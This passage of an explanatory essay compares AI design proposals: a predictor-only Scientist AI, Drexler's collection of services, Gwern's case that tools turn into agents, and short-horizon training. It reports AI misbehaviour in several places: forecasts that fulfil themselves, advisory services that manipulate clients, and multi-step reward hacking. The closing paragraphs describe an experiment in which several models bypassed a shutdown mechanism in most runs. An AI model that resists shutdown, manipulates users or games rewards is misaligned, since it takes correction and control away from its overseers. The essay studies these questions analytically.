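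The design resembles AIXI's predictor without its planner. Its training would minimise a loss, but as in pretraining, this doesn't make the finished system steer the world towards a low loss. Its answers could still affect the world. A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, so a system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

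The paper is a research plan, and nobody knows whether such a system could match current models. Computing the exact average over all theories is intractable, so the system would have to rely on a neural network's approximation, which could contain errors.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, with no need for a single mind that plans for itself. Each service does a bounded task at a customer's request, such as translating a document or designing a component. If no existing service can do a task, other services develop and train one that can. In Drexler's view, the collection is generally intelligent because it can keep adding abilities, and agents are just one of the products it can supply.

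Individual services may well maximise something, but the system they form need not maximise anything. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, which they rank ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function fits these results, though each service has consistent preferences. An operator who noticed the cycle would probably change the voting rule, but could do so separately for each decision, without giving the whole system one set of goals.

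An advisory service trained to get good results for its clients may learn to manipulate their decisions. To avoid this, Drexler also proposes training the service to predict how each option would turn out if the client chose it, so that it is not rewarded for influencing the choice.

Drexler admits that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. The AI industry already partly fits his description, since people buy AI for particular tasks, but a single language model now translates, writes programs and gives medical advice. This is consistent with Drexler's account, because he defines services by what they do and not by the software they run on. However, it makes a collection of services easier to turn into one agent.

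### Whether agents will win the competition

Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) presents the most serious challenge to all these designs. A tool AI only gives advice, and a person decides what to do with it. Gwern argues that agents will beat such tools in two ways:

- They act without waiting for a person. A trading program that needed approval for every trade would lose to one that didn't.
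- They become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how to spend their computing time.

Users can also turn a tool into an agent. Someone with a Scientist AI could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the AI for the probability that each would make a company richer, carries out the action with the highest probability, and repeats. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would plan towards an outcome and would satisfy reading (c).

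In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers argue that making an agent optimise less strongly would significantly reduce its performance, so they don't expect it to be worthwhile. They are more hopeful about limiting the time horizon over which an agent is trained to optimise. In the method they cite, an agent learns only from the short-term results of each step and from an overseer's approval of it, so training never rewards a long scheme for its eventual outcome. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that this prevented some forms of multi-step reward hacking.

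Drexler replies that competition mostly favours giving AI control over fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions, such as how to run a company, leave more time, and mistakes are more serious. A leader can ask for several excellent plans and choose one, which loses little time and keeps the leader in charge. He also argues that an AGI agent offers nothing of value that a full range of services couldn't provide.

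The agents that companies released in 2025 and 2026 support Gwern on the main point. Developers took language models that had learned to predict text, connected them to tools such as web browsers and command lines, and trained them with rewards for finishing tasks. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can spend hours editing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. Customers wanted these agents even though chatbots that only gave advice were already available.

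Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy has held up better. People still choose most of these agents' tasks, and METR found that human researchers were still directing Anthropic's research in October 2026. But people may still have these roles only because the systems can't yet do them well. The real test of Drexler's prediction will come when an AI makes clearly better strategic decisions than its owner, and the owner's rivals have stopped checking their own AIs' decisions.

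Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect systems that plan towards outcomes, but the theorists' picture also requires a utility function, which such systems needn't contain. For example, a coding agent pursues the task in its prompt, and its next user can give it a different task.

Such an agent can still resist being switched off. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models may have prioritised finishing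 the task over an unclear warning, which requires neither a wish to survive nor a utility function.
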